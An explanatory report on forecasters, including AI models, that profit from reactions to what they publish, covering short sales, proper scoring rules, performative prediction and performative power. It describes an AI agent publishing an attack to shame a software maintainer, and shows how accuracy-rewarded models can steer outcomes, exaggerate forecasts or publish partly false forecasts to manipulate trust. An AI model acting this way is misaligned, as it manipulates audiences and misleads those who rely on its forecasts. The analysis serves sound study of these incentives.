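# AI systems that gain from the reactions to what they publish

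## What it means to gain from the reaction to one's own forecast

A publisher of forecasts or advice can be better off when readers act on its words than when they ignore them. Suppose a company runs a program that studies listed firms and posts its conclusions online. On Monday the company sells a manufacturer's shares short, a trade that makes money if the price drops. On Tuesday, with the shares at $50, the program posts a forecast that they will fall 10% within the week. Some readers who own the shares sell them. By Thursday the price is $45, and the company closes its trade with a gain of about $5 per share. The forecast has also come true, at least partly because readers acted on it.

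Three conditions define such a case. Somebody publishes a forecast, an analysis, a rating or advice to a single customer. An audience reacts by doing something it would not otherwise have done. The publisher gains from that reaction. A stake is anything that makes a publisher better or worse off depending on how its audience reacts; here it is the short position. The problem arises only when all three conditions hold. A company that shorts the shares and publishes nothing has only placed a bet, and an analyst on a fixed salary whose forecast frightens off every buyer has influence but nothing to gain from it.

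The hard part is usually showing that the publisher profited from the reaction, since prices move for many reasons. Hunterbrook, an American firm, combines a newsroom with a trading fund. Nieman Lab (2024), relaying the Financial Times, reported that the firm planned for reporters to work from publicly available material and for the fund to trade before the article appeared. According to Hedgeweek, the fund bought shares in Joby Aviation, a maker of electric aircraft, before the newsroom published evidence of undisclosed flight tests, and sold after the price rose. Joby's own announcement of more manufacturing capacity also contributed to the rise. Some of the profit therefore came from the reaction to the article and some from the company's news, and one cannot tell from the share price how much came from each. The trade also shows that a publisher can profit from good news as well as bad.

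The definition does not require a computer, and AI authorship alone does not meet it. In August 2026 the investor Stanley Druckenmiller published a column criticising the US Treasury secretary's intervention in the bond market, then acknowledged that he had written it with AI (Roush, 2026, *WSJ op-ed from hedge fund manager written by AI*). The column would fall within this report's subject if he had a holding whose value depended on readers' response, but Roush mentions none.

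Audiences seem to respond to machine-written analysis. Peng, a finance scholar at Baruch College, and co-authors studied AI content from 2022 to 2024. On Reddit's WallStreetBets, an unmoderated forum for amateur traders, AI content prompted discussion and increased noise trading, which is trading not based on real information. On the curated site Seeking Alpha, it helped prices reflect information. Forum users turned to AI when amateur buying was already heavy, so some of that trading might have happened anyway.

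### Kinds of stake

| Stake | What makes the publisher better off |
|---|---|
| Market position | The price moves the way the publisher has bet |
| Accuracy score | The outcome lands close to the forecast |
| Training reward | Readers' responses, or the outcome, raise the number that training maximises |
| Fees and attention | More people read, subscribe or renew |
| Token or other asset tied to the publisher | Demand for the asset rises with the publisher's fame |

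An accuracy score can give an AI system or its developer a stake in how people react to its forecasts, even if neither trades on them. *Prophet Arena*, the benchmark that *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) introduced, ranks language models by how well they forecast, and a developer has reasons to want a high rank. If the forecasts reach people who can affect the outcome, the developer gains when their reactions make the forecasts come true. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) gives the example of an AI that predicts share prices, which might influence whether people buy or sell, and so whether its predictions come true.

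A training reward is a number used to adjust a model so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. Its formula can be the same as that of a benchmark score. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) shows that the score it uses to evaluate a forecasting model is identical to a training reward from earlier work. Whether the reward gives the model a stake in people's reactions depends on timing. A forecast can change the answer if it is published and people respond before the reward is assigned, but not if the event was already over when the model made the forecast.

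An essay that moves the market is worth money to a newsletter even when the newsletter has no bet on the market. Gains in fees and attention are easy to overlook because the publisher can truthfully deny having traded. On 22 February 2026 the newsletter firm Citrini Research published an essay, written with Alap Shah, in the form of a memo from June 2028. In its scenario, as summarised by Fortune (2026), AI has displaced white-collar workers, unemployment is at 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38%. *"Alchemist" who earned 200%* (Fahrutdinov) reported that the real index closed down more than 1% the next day and software shares fell more than 4%. Citrini had no short positions in three of the companies that the essay named and that then fell, and its model portfolio held AI stocks such as Nvidia. But it sells research by subscription, and its founder told Bloomberg that he would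 not have given the essay away had he known that stocks would react.

The size of that reaction is uncertain too. IBM had its worst day since 2000, but The Irish Times' *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) pointed to another cause. The AI company Anthropic had announced that its tools could handle Cobol, the old programming language at the core of IBM's legacy business.

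### Who benefits

In the opening example, one company ran the program and held the trading account, but these roles often belong to different parties. A model gains only in the sense that its reward goes up. The operator, who runs the system and decides what it posts, gains readers and fees. The owner, who holds the assets behind the system, receives the trading profit. Hunterbrook formally separates the author, Hunterbrook Media, from the investor, its affiliated fund Hunterbrook Capital. Hunterbrook Media's *Congress Releases Confidential Files Detailing Requests by AMD and Nvidia* (November 2026), a report on the two companies' chip-export applications, disclosed that the fund was short AMD.

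The right fix depends on whether the owner or the model gains from the reaction. Suppose a program whose training has nothing to do with prices produces fifty honest forecasts a day, and its operator posts only the three that favour the owner's positions. Readers get a slanted picture, and no change to the model would help. In another case, a model rewarded for forecasts that come true may learn to push events towards them, even if its owner holds no shares and would strongly object.

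Outsiders sometimes don't know who is behind a system or what would count as a gain for it. In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library, after he rejected its code. The agent's operator came forward only later. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the volunteer's own account, describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. If he is right, the gain at stake was the acceptance of a code change, not money.

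### Neighbouring cases

Gaining from the reaction to one's own forecast need not involve insider trading, which depends on information that the public lacks. The company in the opening example might have used only published accounts. Hunterbrook builds its model on this difference. Hunterbrook Media tells would-be informants that its lawyers may pass inside information to an organisation that does report from inside sources. Hunterbrook's fund knows before other traders that an article is coming, but that is knowledge of its own side's plans. American securities law has a separate term, scalping, for recommending a security while secretly intending to trade against the recommendation.

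A rough test for the difference between ordinary bias and a gain from readers' reactions is to imagine that the forecast is never published. The bias would remain, but the gain would disappear. An analyst who is too optimistic about every airline, for example, would be too optimistic even in a private notebook. The test relies on a distinction that the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani drew in 1954 between private predictions, which cannot affect events, and public ones, which can. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of later work in machine learning, starts from the same distinction.

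A forecaster who wants to persuade people but receives no income, score or reward from their reaction also falls outside the definition. For example, a road-safety campaigner may publish a forecast of holiday deaths to frighten drivers into slowing down, and may be delighted when the forecast turns out too high. One could still object to the tactic as manipulation, but not as a conflict of interest.

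Lying is the most misleading comparison, because a publisher with a stake in the reaction need not assert anything it believes is false. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* defines a report as honest if it reflects the model's beliefs, assuming a model can be said to have explicit beliefs. Such a publisher can meet that standard every time and still choose which true things to publish, when, how prominently, and what to leave out. A literally true statement that misleads through its omissions is a half-truth, but even a full and fair statement may be published for its effect. The preface to the Citrini essay, reproduced in OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, calls the essay "a scenario, not a prediction". Shares still fell, even though a scenario makes no claim about the future that could turn out false.

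Steering is choosing what to publish for its effect on the audience or the outcome, not for its truth. Fact-checking will not detect it. Hunterbrook's AMD article drew on records that a congressional committee had released the day before. It disclosed that the committee had accused neither company of specific wrongdoing and that the fund was short. A reader can confirm every figure in such an article and still not know whether it would have appeared that day, or at all, if the fund had held no position.

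### How a short sale and an option pay

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and later buys the same number back to return to the lender. In the example from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *An Introduction to Short Sales*, an investor borrows a share and sells it at $60. If the price drops to $40, the investor buys it back and keeps $20, less costs. If the price climbs to $80, the investor loses $20. The most a short seller can make is the original sale price, since a share cannot fall below zero, but the possible loss is unlimited. The short seller also pays interest on the loan and owes the lender any dividends, so a quick fall in the price is more profitable than a slow one.

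Options make speed matter more. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, until a set date. A call option gives the right to buy, and gains value when the share price rises. The SEC's *An Introduction to Options* gives the example of a stock that trades at $72 and a put with a strike price of $70. The put costs $2.20 a share, and one contract covers 100 shares, so the buyer pays $220. Two weeks later the stock is at $60, and the buyer sells the contract for $1,020, making a profit of $800. If the stock had been at $75 on the final day, the contract would have expired worthless and the buyer would have lost only the $220.

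Someone who had shorted 100 of the same shares at $72 would have made $1,200 from the fall to $60, more than the put buyer made. But the short seller would have had to sell $7,200 worth of borrowed stock and risk unlimited losses, while the put buyer risked $220 and came away with more than four times as much. Some options last only a week, so a publisher who holds one needs the forecast to move the price within that week. If the shares recover the following month, the profit is unaffected.

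### How a scoring rule pays

A forecaster with no market position may still be paid under a scoring rule, a formula that sets the payment according to the forecast and the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes the usual set-up. The principal (the person or body that asks for the forecast) agrees the formula with the forecaster in advance and pays once the outcome is known.

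Some scoring formulas reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster thinks a share has a 70% chance of falling this week, and the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a fall as 1 and anything else as 0. Stating 0.7 honestly gives a penalty of 0.3 if the share falls and 0.7 if it does not, an average of 0.42. Stating 1.0 gives no penalty if the share falls and a penalty of 1 if it does not, an average of 0.30, so the forecaster does best by claiming a certainty that the evidence does not support.

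In 1950 Glenn Brier, a meteorologist, proposed a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit in this way, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, recount. The Brier score, also known as the quadratic score, squares the distance:

penalty = (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For the forecaster who believes in a 70% chance, the figures become:

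| Stated probability | Penalty if the share falls | Penalty if it does not | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The honest answer now has the lowest expected penalty, and this holds for any belief. If q is the true chance of the event, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. Another common proper rule is the logarithmic score, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

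Brier scores in this form run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives as a baseline for an unskilled predictor. When the score is a payment, as in Boeken and colleagues' version, it is negated, so higher is better.

Trading profit lacks this property. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses the Brier score partly because an agent can raise its profit by betting heavily on near-certain events, even if its other forecasts are poor. The Brier score also penalizes small distortions only lightly. Exaggerating a forecast from 0.70 to 0.75 adds only 0.0025 to the expected penalty, so a forecaster who also holds a short position may find the exaggeration well worthwhile.

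Even with no side bet, the algebra works only if q does not depend on the forecaster's choice of p. John McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the principal can influence the event. That assumption holds for a forecast of tomorrow's rain, but not for the forecast that sent the manufacturer's shares from $50 to $45. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can stop favouring honesty when the forecast changes the probability.

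## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A performative forecast is one whose publication raises or lowers the probability of what it forecasts. When a navigation app predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it. When a bank predicts that a borrower will probably default, it charges a higher interest rate, and the extra cost makes default more likely. Economists and sociologists argued about such forecasts decades before machine learning researchers studied them, asking whether a forecaster could publish a number that would still be right after people had read it.

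### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts

As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, many of Oskar Morgenstern's contemporaries hoped to chart the course of the economy with the new statistics of the 1920s. Morgenstern, an economist who later helped to found game theory, argued in 1928 that this was impossible. He held that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and invalidated the forecast. If a trusted institute forecasts a wheat shortage, for example, farmers may sow more wheat and prevent the shortage. Better data would not help the institute, because publishing the forecast causes the error.

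A forecast that changes the outcome may bring it closer to the forecast, so Morgenstern's conclusion does not follow from his premise. The sociologist Robert Merton made this case famous in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which imagines a solvent bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the bank fails, although it would have survived for years without the rumour. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that prompts new behaviour that makes the belief true. He mentioned self-defeating forecasts only in a footnote, where he called them "suicidal" prophecies. He thought both kinds occur only in human affairs, noting that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit.

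Merton also noticed that the person who spread the rumour can point to the failed bank as proof that they were right. We therefore can't tell from a record of correct forecasts alone whether a forecaster foresaw the failure or caused it. Someone who shorted the bank's shares before starting the rumour would profit from the failure and gain a reputation for accurate forecasting.

Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy is narrower than that of a performative forecast, because it requires the belief to be false at the start. A performative forecast may be roughly right all along and shift the probability of the predicted event by only a few points.

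### When a correct public forecast exists

Two papers in 1954 used mathematics to answer the pessimists. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied price forecasts, and Herbert Simon studied election polls. Both papers showed that if people react to a forecast smoothly enough, at least one possible forecast will come true after it is published. For a forecast of a single number between 0 and 1, such as a probability or a vote share, the argument has four steps.

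1. Let p be the published forecast and R(p) the outcome that follows once people have reacted to it.
2. A forecast is correct if R(p) = p. Such a forecast is a fixed point.
3. Look at the gap R(p) − p. At p = 0 it cannot be negative, because no outcome lies below 0. At p = 1 it cannot be positive, because no outcome lies above 1.
4. Suppose R is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome. Then the gap cannot get from one side of zero to the other without being zero somewhere, and wherever it is zero the forecast is correct.

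Simon's version of the argument was a drawing of a square, with the forecast on the horizontal side, the outcome on the vertical side, and a diagonal along which the two are equal. Any unbroken line from the left side to the right side that stays within the square must touch the diagonal.

Here is a simple reaction of this kind. Suppose that publishing a forecast p makes the true probability of an event, say a fall in a company's shares this month, equal to

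R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

Suppose an event's probability is 0.3 + 0.5p when the forecaster publishes p, so it is 0.3 if the forecaster publishes 0 and 0.8 if the forecaster publishes 1. At the fixed point, the published forecast equals the resulting probability, so p = 0.3 + 0.5p, which gives p = 0.6.

A forecaster who does not know the formula can still approach 0.6 by trial and error if the same situation keeps recurring. Suppose the first forecast is 0, and the event then happens 30% of the time. The forecaster publishes 0.3 next, and the frequency rises to 0.45. Publishing 0.45 raises it to 0.525, and publishing 0.525 raises it to 0.5625. Each round halves the remaining distance to 0.6.

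Polls can also change the results they forecast. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, describe how some voters shift towards the party that leads in the polls (the bandwagon effect) and others towards the party that trails (the underdog effect). Suppose a candidate would win 52% of the vote after a poll that showed a tie, and each point above 50 in the published poll reduces the candidate's share by 0.2 points through sympathy for the rival. If a pollster publishes 52%, the candidate gets 51.6%. The forecast would match the result if the pollster published 51.67%. If voters instead moved towards the leader to the same degree, the correct figure would be 52.5%.

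The argument fails if the reaction jumps. Suppose a website forecasts the chance of a traffic jam on a mountain road. If the forecast is 50% or more, every driver stays away and there is no jam. If it is below 50%, every driver sets out and a jam is certain. Every possible forecast is therefore wrong, and a website that revised each forecast to match the last result would alternate between 0% and 100% forever. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded the machine-learning study of the subject, uses a reaction of this form to show that a fixed point may not exist.

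No crowd reacts in a strictly continuous way, because drivers and voters come in whole numbers. This matters little if people have different thresholds. If 10,000 drivers each decide to stay off the road at a slightly different stated risk, the number driving changes by one at a time, and some forecast will be very nearly right. The problem is serious when many people share a threshold, as when a group of funds must all sell a bond once its rating drops below a certain grade.

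Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Even where a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may have no way to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every equation in the model, including how far the audience will believe the forecast. If readers in the share example believed the forecaster only half as much, the probability of the event would become 0.3 + 0.25p, and the correct forecast would drop from 0.6 to 0.4. A forecaster who didn't know this and published 0.6 would see the event happen only 45% of the time.

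There can also be several correct forecasts. In Merton's bank, a published failure risk of 1% might leave depositors calm, so that about 1% of such banks fail, while a published risk of 99% might start a run that ruins 99% of them. Palacio-Vera traces the difference to how people respond to one another. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, while "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. When everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast completely, a correct public forecast is possible even if the forecaster could not have made a correct private one. Palacio-Vera adds that forecasters who knew exactly how far people believed them could publish a false forecast while privately holding the correct one.

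When several forecasts would each prove correct if published, a publisher with a stake in the outcome can choose the one that benefits it most. Anyone who then checks that forecast against the outcome will find no error.

### Retraining a model on people who react to it

Machine-learning developers meet the same problem when a deployed model's error rate climbs. They usually retrain the model on newer data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a two-step cycle in which the developer fits the model to the data, and deploying the model then changes the data. Perdomo and colleagues formalized this cycle.

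They describe a model by its parameters, θ, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the distribution of data that appears after the developer deploys the model with those parameters. In the share example the model has a single parameter, the forecast p itself, and D(p) is an event with probability 0.3 + 0.5p. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on one piece of data z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

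PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

In ordinary machine learning, the data distribution doesn't depend on which model is deployed. Here θ appears in both the loss and the distribution, which leads to two ideas of a good model. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data produced by deploying it. Retraining a stable model on that data gives back the same model, so stability is the machine-learning counterpart of a fixed point. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk when each model is judged on the data it would itself produce.

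Developers can check whether a model is stable by fitting a new model to data collected after deployment and seeing whether the new one does any better on that data. Checking whether a model is optimal is much harder, because developers can't tell from this data how people would have reacted to a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the incoming data never contradict the model, even if a better one exists.

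Perdomo and colleagues also proved when repeated retraining leads to a stable model. Their condition involves three numbers. The sensitivity, ε, limits how strongly people react: if two models differ by some amount, the resulting distributions differ by at most ε times that amount. The authors measure the difference between distributions by how much probability one must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The strong convexity, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, so a high γ means that the data single out one model clearly. The smoothness, β, is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

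ε < γ / β

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

The share example meets the condition. Changing the forecast by some amount changes the probability by half that amount, so ε = 0.5. The loss is the Brier score's squared penalty, (p − y)². Its curvature gives γ = 2 and its slope, 2(p − y), gives β = 2, so ε is below the limit γ/β = 1. The predicted shrinking factor is also 0.5, which matches the sequence 0, 0.3, 0.45, 0.525, where each step is half the previous one. The stable forecast is 0.6, though a forecaster could get a better Brier score by publishing a higher forecast.

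Retraining can fail to reach a fixed point even when one exists. If the reaction to a forecast p is self-defeating and makes the event's probability 1 − p, then a forecast of 0.5 is correct. But a forecaster who starts at 0.2 will see the event happen 80% of the time, publish 0.8, see it happen 20% of the time, and go back to 0.2. Here ε equals 1, so the condition fails. Perdomo and colleagues proved that dropping any one of their three assumptions can stop retraining from converging.

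The theorem does not apply directly to language models, because the loss of a large neural network is not strongly convex in its parameters. The basic version also assumes that the developer observes the whole distribution, but in practice developers train on a sample. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) studies the case where both the people in the sample and the wider population react to predictions. In one of its examples, a forecast of long unemployment can get a job seeker a place on a training course, which improves their chance of finding work and so changes the outcome being forecast. The paper proves limits on how far a model's error on the sample can differ from its error on the population when people react in this way.

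### Learning and steering

Once people react to a model's predictions, the model can reduce its error by fitting their behaviour better or by changing that behaviour into something easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin to show how this can make stable models differ from optimal ones.

In their example, each coin carries a mark, plus or minus. With numbers chosen here for illustration, plus coins land heads 70% of the time when the model forecasts 50% for every coin. If the model instead forecasts 0.5 + θ for plus coins, the coins react, and their frequency of heads becomes 0.7 + 0.2θ. The same holds for minus coins with heads and tails swapped. The table compares three models. The old data were collected when the model forecast 50% for every coin, and the loss is the average squared error.

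| Forecast for plus coins | Actual frequency after publication | Loss on old data | Loss after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.210 | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.213 | 0.188 |
| 83% | 77% | 0.228 | 0.183 |

A developer who fits the old data gets the 70% forecast. The 75% forecast is stable because it matches the frequency it produces. The 83% forecast has the lowest loss after publication, although it overstates the frequency by more than six points and fits the old data worst. It pushes the coins further from even odds, which makes them easier to predict, and this lowers the loss by more than the overstatement raises it.

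Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, split the performative risk to separate the two effects. If φ is the model already in use and θ its replacement, then

PR(θ) = loss of θ on D(φ) + [loss of θ on D(θ) − loss of θ on D(φ)]

Learning makes the first term small by fitting the model to existing data. Steering makes the bracketed term negative by moving people to a distribution on which the model does better. Publishing the 70% forecast lowers the loss by 0.016, while publishing the 83% forecast lowers it by more than 0.04.

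Hardt and colleagues had digital platforms in mind. A video site can earn more by learning what viewers like. It can also steer viewers towards addictive content, or reward creators for making similar videos each time, so that audiences become more predictable. The distinction between learning and steering applies whether the objective is accuracy, revenue or any other measure.

A forecaster's data limits how it can steer outcomes. Retraining on past data fits the new model to the reactions that the last one caused, so it tends towards the stable model. To find the optimal model, a developer needs evidence about reactions to forecasts that the model has not yet published. Randomised experiments or an explicit model of the audience can supply that evidence. A developer who tries out many published AI forecasts on questions that are still open, and keeps the versions that score best, will also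 select for influence, even if nobody intended it.

### Measuring how much a publisher can steer

A publisher can steer only as far as people respond to what it publishes. Performative power is a measure of how much a publisher can change its audience's behaviour by changing its outputs. Hardt and colleagues define it as

P = the largest value, over all actions f in F, of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

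U is the set of people affected and |U| is how many there are. F is the set of actions open to the publisher. For each person u, z(u) is that person's behaviour now and z_f(u) is what it would be if the publisher took action f. dist measures the difference between the two, and E averages over random variation. The formula gives the largest average change in behaviour that any available action would cause.

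In the share example, suppose the behaviour of interest is the probability of a fall and the publisher currently forecasts 0.6. Publishing 0 would lower the probability from 0.6 to 0.3, and publishing 1 would raise it to 0.8. The publisher's performative power is the larger of these changes, 0.3. If an editor limited any change in the forecast to 0.1, the publisher's performative power would be only 0.05. An investigator must therefore decide which actions to count before measuring performative power.

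Hardt and colleagues proved that performative power limits how much more a publisher can gain by steering people than by ordinary learning. A publisher with very little of this power can do almost no better than fit the existing data. The researchers compare such a publisher to a small seller who must accept the market price. In their model of competing firms, a monopoly can have a lot of power, and more if it can tailor decisions to each person. If two firms offer perfect substitutes, their power can fall to zero. By this argument, a forecaster with many equally trusted rivals would find it hard to influence anyone. Performative power measures how much a publisher could steer people, so a high value is not evidence that it has done so.

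Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured performative power on real search engines. They took their question from an antitrust case in which part of the dispute was how much traffic a search engine can redirect by rearranging its page. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison-shopping service in search results, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024.

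The researchers built a browser extension that could change Google and Bing results pages before the user saw them. For each search, it randomly showed either the normal page or an altered one. Some altered pages swapped two of the top three results, while others hid advertisements or shopping boxes. The set-up usually took about 40 milliseconds, too short for users to notice. Eighty-five people used the extension between September 2023 and January 2024 and made 56,971 clicks. The researchers dropped each person's first four days, in case knowing about the study affected their behaviour, and removed clicks that they could not classify reliably. That left 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

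Moving Google's top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. That is a relative loss of about 44%, though the paper's introduction gives 42%. Moving it down two places cost it 27 percentage points, more than half its clicks. The effect was larger still when the page also carried advertisements or a shopping box:

| Change to the page, on searches where a shopping box normally appears | Share of clicks lost by the top result |
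|---|---|
| Add the shopping box | 23% |
| Add advertisements and the box | 44% |
| Move the result down one place and add the box | 53% |
| Move it down one place and add advertisements and the box | 66% |

The figures in the table come from only 3.2% of recorded events. The other results are based on far more data, and because of the randomisation, link quality is unlikely to explain them. The European Commission had found an effect of similar size for a two-place move in the United Kingdom. However, the participants were acquaintances and contacts of the researchers, and they had nothing to lose by clicking. The study does not show how many people would sell shares because a forecaster told them to.

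Whichever result the extension placed first got the most clicks on average. If a search engine learned from clicks, they would therefore confirm its ranking, but they would also have confirmed a somewhat different one, so more than one ranking could be a fixed point. Quality still mattered, since Google's own first choice got more clicks in the top position than other results did when the extension put them there.

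A model's influence also differs from the harm it does. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, proposes a grid that classifies models by how strongly they affect their surroundings and how serious that effect is. A route planner may redirect thousands of drivers and delay each by ten minutes, while a rumour that leads only a small fraction of depositors to withdraw their money could destroy a bank.

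### Forecasts for people who depend on one another

The basic theory assumes that one borrower's reaction to a credit score does not alter another's. But depositors, voters and traders care what everyone else will do. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2024; presented at the AISTATS machine-learning conference in 2025) studies forecasts in such a group with proofs and computer simulations.

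The game is about preventing a shared disaster. Each player starts with an endowment and can pay part of it towards prevention. Everyone risks losing their endowment unless enough players contribute. A forecaster announces who will contribute, and the players then choose what is best for themselves given the forecast.

Ten players each start with an endowment of 1. Contributing costs 0.2, and if fewer than five players contribute, everyone faces a 40% chance of losing everything. A player gains by contributing only if exactly four others do, because paying 0.2 then removes an expected loss of 0.4. If the forecaster predicts seven contributors, every player concludes that the group will manage without them, and nobody contributes. The forecaster retrains on this result and predicts no contributors. Every player sees that a single contribution would be useless, so again nobody contributes.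 The forecast is now accurate, and all ten players face the 40% risk.

A forecast that named exactly five contributors would have been just as accurate. Each of the five would see that the group needed their contribution, and the other five could safely contribute nothing. But in this ten-player game, retraining reaches the good outcome only if the first forecast names exactly five. Góis and colleagues proved that in a fully connected group of players who trust the forecast completely, retraining for accuracy settles within two steps. The probability that it settles on an outcome where nobody contributes approaches 1 as the group grows.

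They then trained neural networks as forecasters for networks of 20 players over 20 rounds. Here the players' trust in a forecaster depended on its past accuracy. Forecasters trained for accuracy produced very little cooperation, except when the group needed only a small share of its members to contribute. Forecasters trained to maximise the number of successful groups produced more cooperation but were less accurate. The training required knowing the players' decision rule, which a real publisher would not know, and real people may be more willing to contribute than these players were.

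The result weakens a common defence of accuracy as a neutral goal. If two forecasts are equally accurate and one leads to disaster, rewarding accuracy alone gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the other. Góis and colleagues relate this to a philosophical disagreement, which Khosrowi set out in 2023, over whether modellers should aim only for stable, accurate predictions or also judge a model by its effects, such as the deaths a pandemic forecast prevents. Judging by effects brings the modeller's values into the forecast, since somebody must decide how to weigh public health against personal freedom. Góis and colleagues reply that ignoring the effects can do more harm than considering them.

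The need to keep people's trust limits how far a forecaster can steer them, but does not prevent steering. In a version of the game with three players in a row, the group did best if the middle player contributed, even though that player would have done better by holding back. To get that outcome, the forecaster had to publish partly wrong forecasts, which the middle player gradually stopped believing. The best long-run policy was to publish such forecasts until trust ran low, rebuild it with an accurate forecast, and start again. Sometimes the quickest way to rebuild trust was to predict an outcome the player did not expect and then bring it about. Góis and colleagues do not model manipulation, but a publisher who wanted trading profits instead of cooperation could follow the same policy.

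## Why a reward for accuracy can distort a forecast

A forecaster that owns no shares and charges no fees can still have a stake in what happens. Suppose it is rewarded only for a low Brier score and publishes a 60% chance that a company's shares will fall this month. Its penalty will be 0.16 if the shares fall and 0.36 if they do not, so once it has published, it is 0.20 better off if they fall.

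A forecaster that states a probability p receives a penalty of p² if the event doesn't happen and (1 − p)² if it does, a difference of 2p − 1. At 50%, the penalty is the same either way. At 90%, the penalty is 0.8 lower if the event happens, and at 10% it is 0.8 higher.

*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, explains this distortion through a betting market. Maximising a proper score is mathematically equivalent to trading in such a market. A trader can buy securities that pay $1 if a candidate wins. If she buys at every price up to 60 cents and then stops, she reveals that she puts the chance of a win at 60%. But she now owns securities that pay only if the candidate wins, so she may buy a few more at a loss if the purchase makes a win more likely and raises the value of those she already holds.

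### The argument in four premises

1. The forecaster publishes whichever forecast has the highest expected score.
2. A different forecast would give the event a different probability.
3. The forecaster's choice of forecast reflects that difference.
4. Some probabilities are easier to forecast than others. An honest forecaster expects a Brier penalty of q(1 − q), where q is the true chance. That is 0.25 for an even chance, 0.09 for a 90% chance and nothing for a certainty.

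If all four conditions hold, the honest forecast generally does not score best. At a fixed point the forecast is exactly right, and because the Brier score squares the error, a very small exaggeration adds almost no penalty. The same exaggeration pushes the event towards certainty, which improves the score roughly in proportion to the exaggeration. If the exaggeration is small enough, this improvement is larger than the penalty.

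The fourth premise holds under every strictly proper rule, meaning any rule under which only reporting the true belief earns the best expected score. The statisticians Gneiting and Raftery proved in 2007 that under any such rule, the expected score of an honest forecast, plotted against the probability, is a curve that bends upwards. Such a curve cannot be flat, so an honest forecaster always expects a higher score at some probabilities than at others. The same bend gives false reports a lower expected score when the forecast has no influence, so removing it would also remove the reason to be honest.

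### The share example

In the share example, publishing p makes the probability of a fall q = 0.3 + 0.5p, and the only fixed point is 60%. The expected score is

−[q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²] = −(q − 2qp + p²) = −0.3 + 0.1p

The score rises until p = 1, so the forecaster scores best by announcing that the shares are certain to fall, even though they then fall only 80% of the time. The table splits the penalty into the part due to being wrong and the part due to the event being uncertain.

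| Published forecast | Resulting probability | Penalty for error, (p − q)² | Penalty for uncertainty, q(1 − q) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 | −0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.00 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 | −0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.20 |

A principal who hired forecasters on their Brier scores would choose the one who says 100% over the honest one. The principal could still catch the exaggeration by checking how often the events the forecaster puts at 100% happen.

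The logarithmic score gives a milder result because its penalty is infinite when an event forecast as certain does not happen. Under that score, the best report is about 82%, and the shares then fall about 71% of the time.

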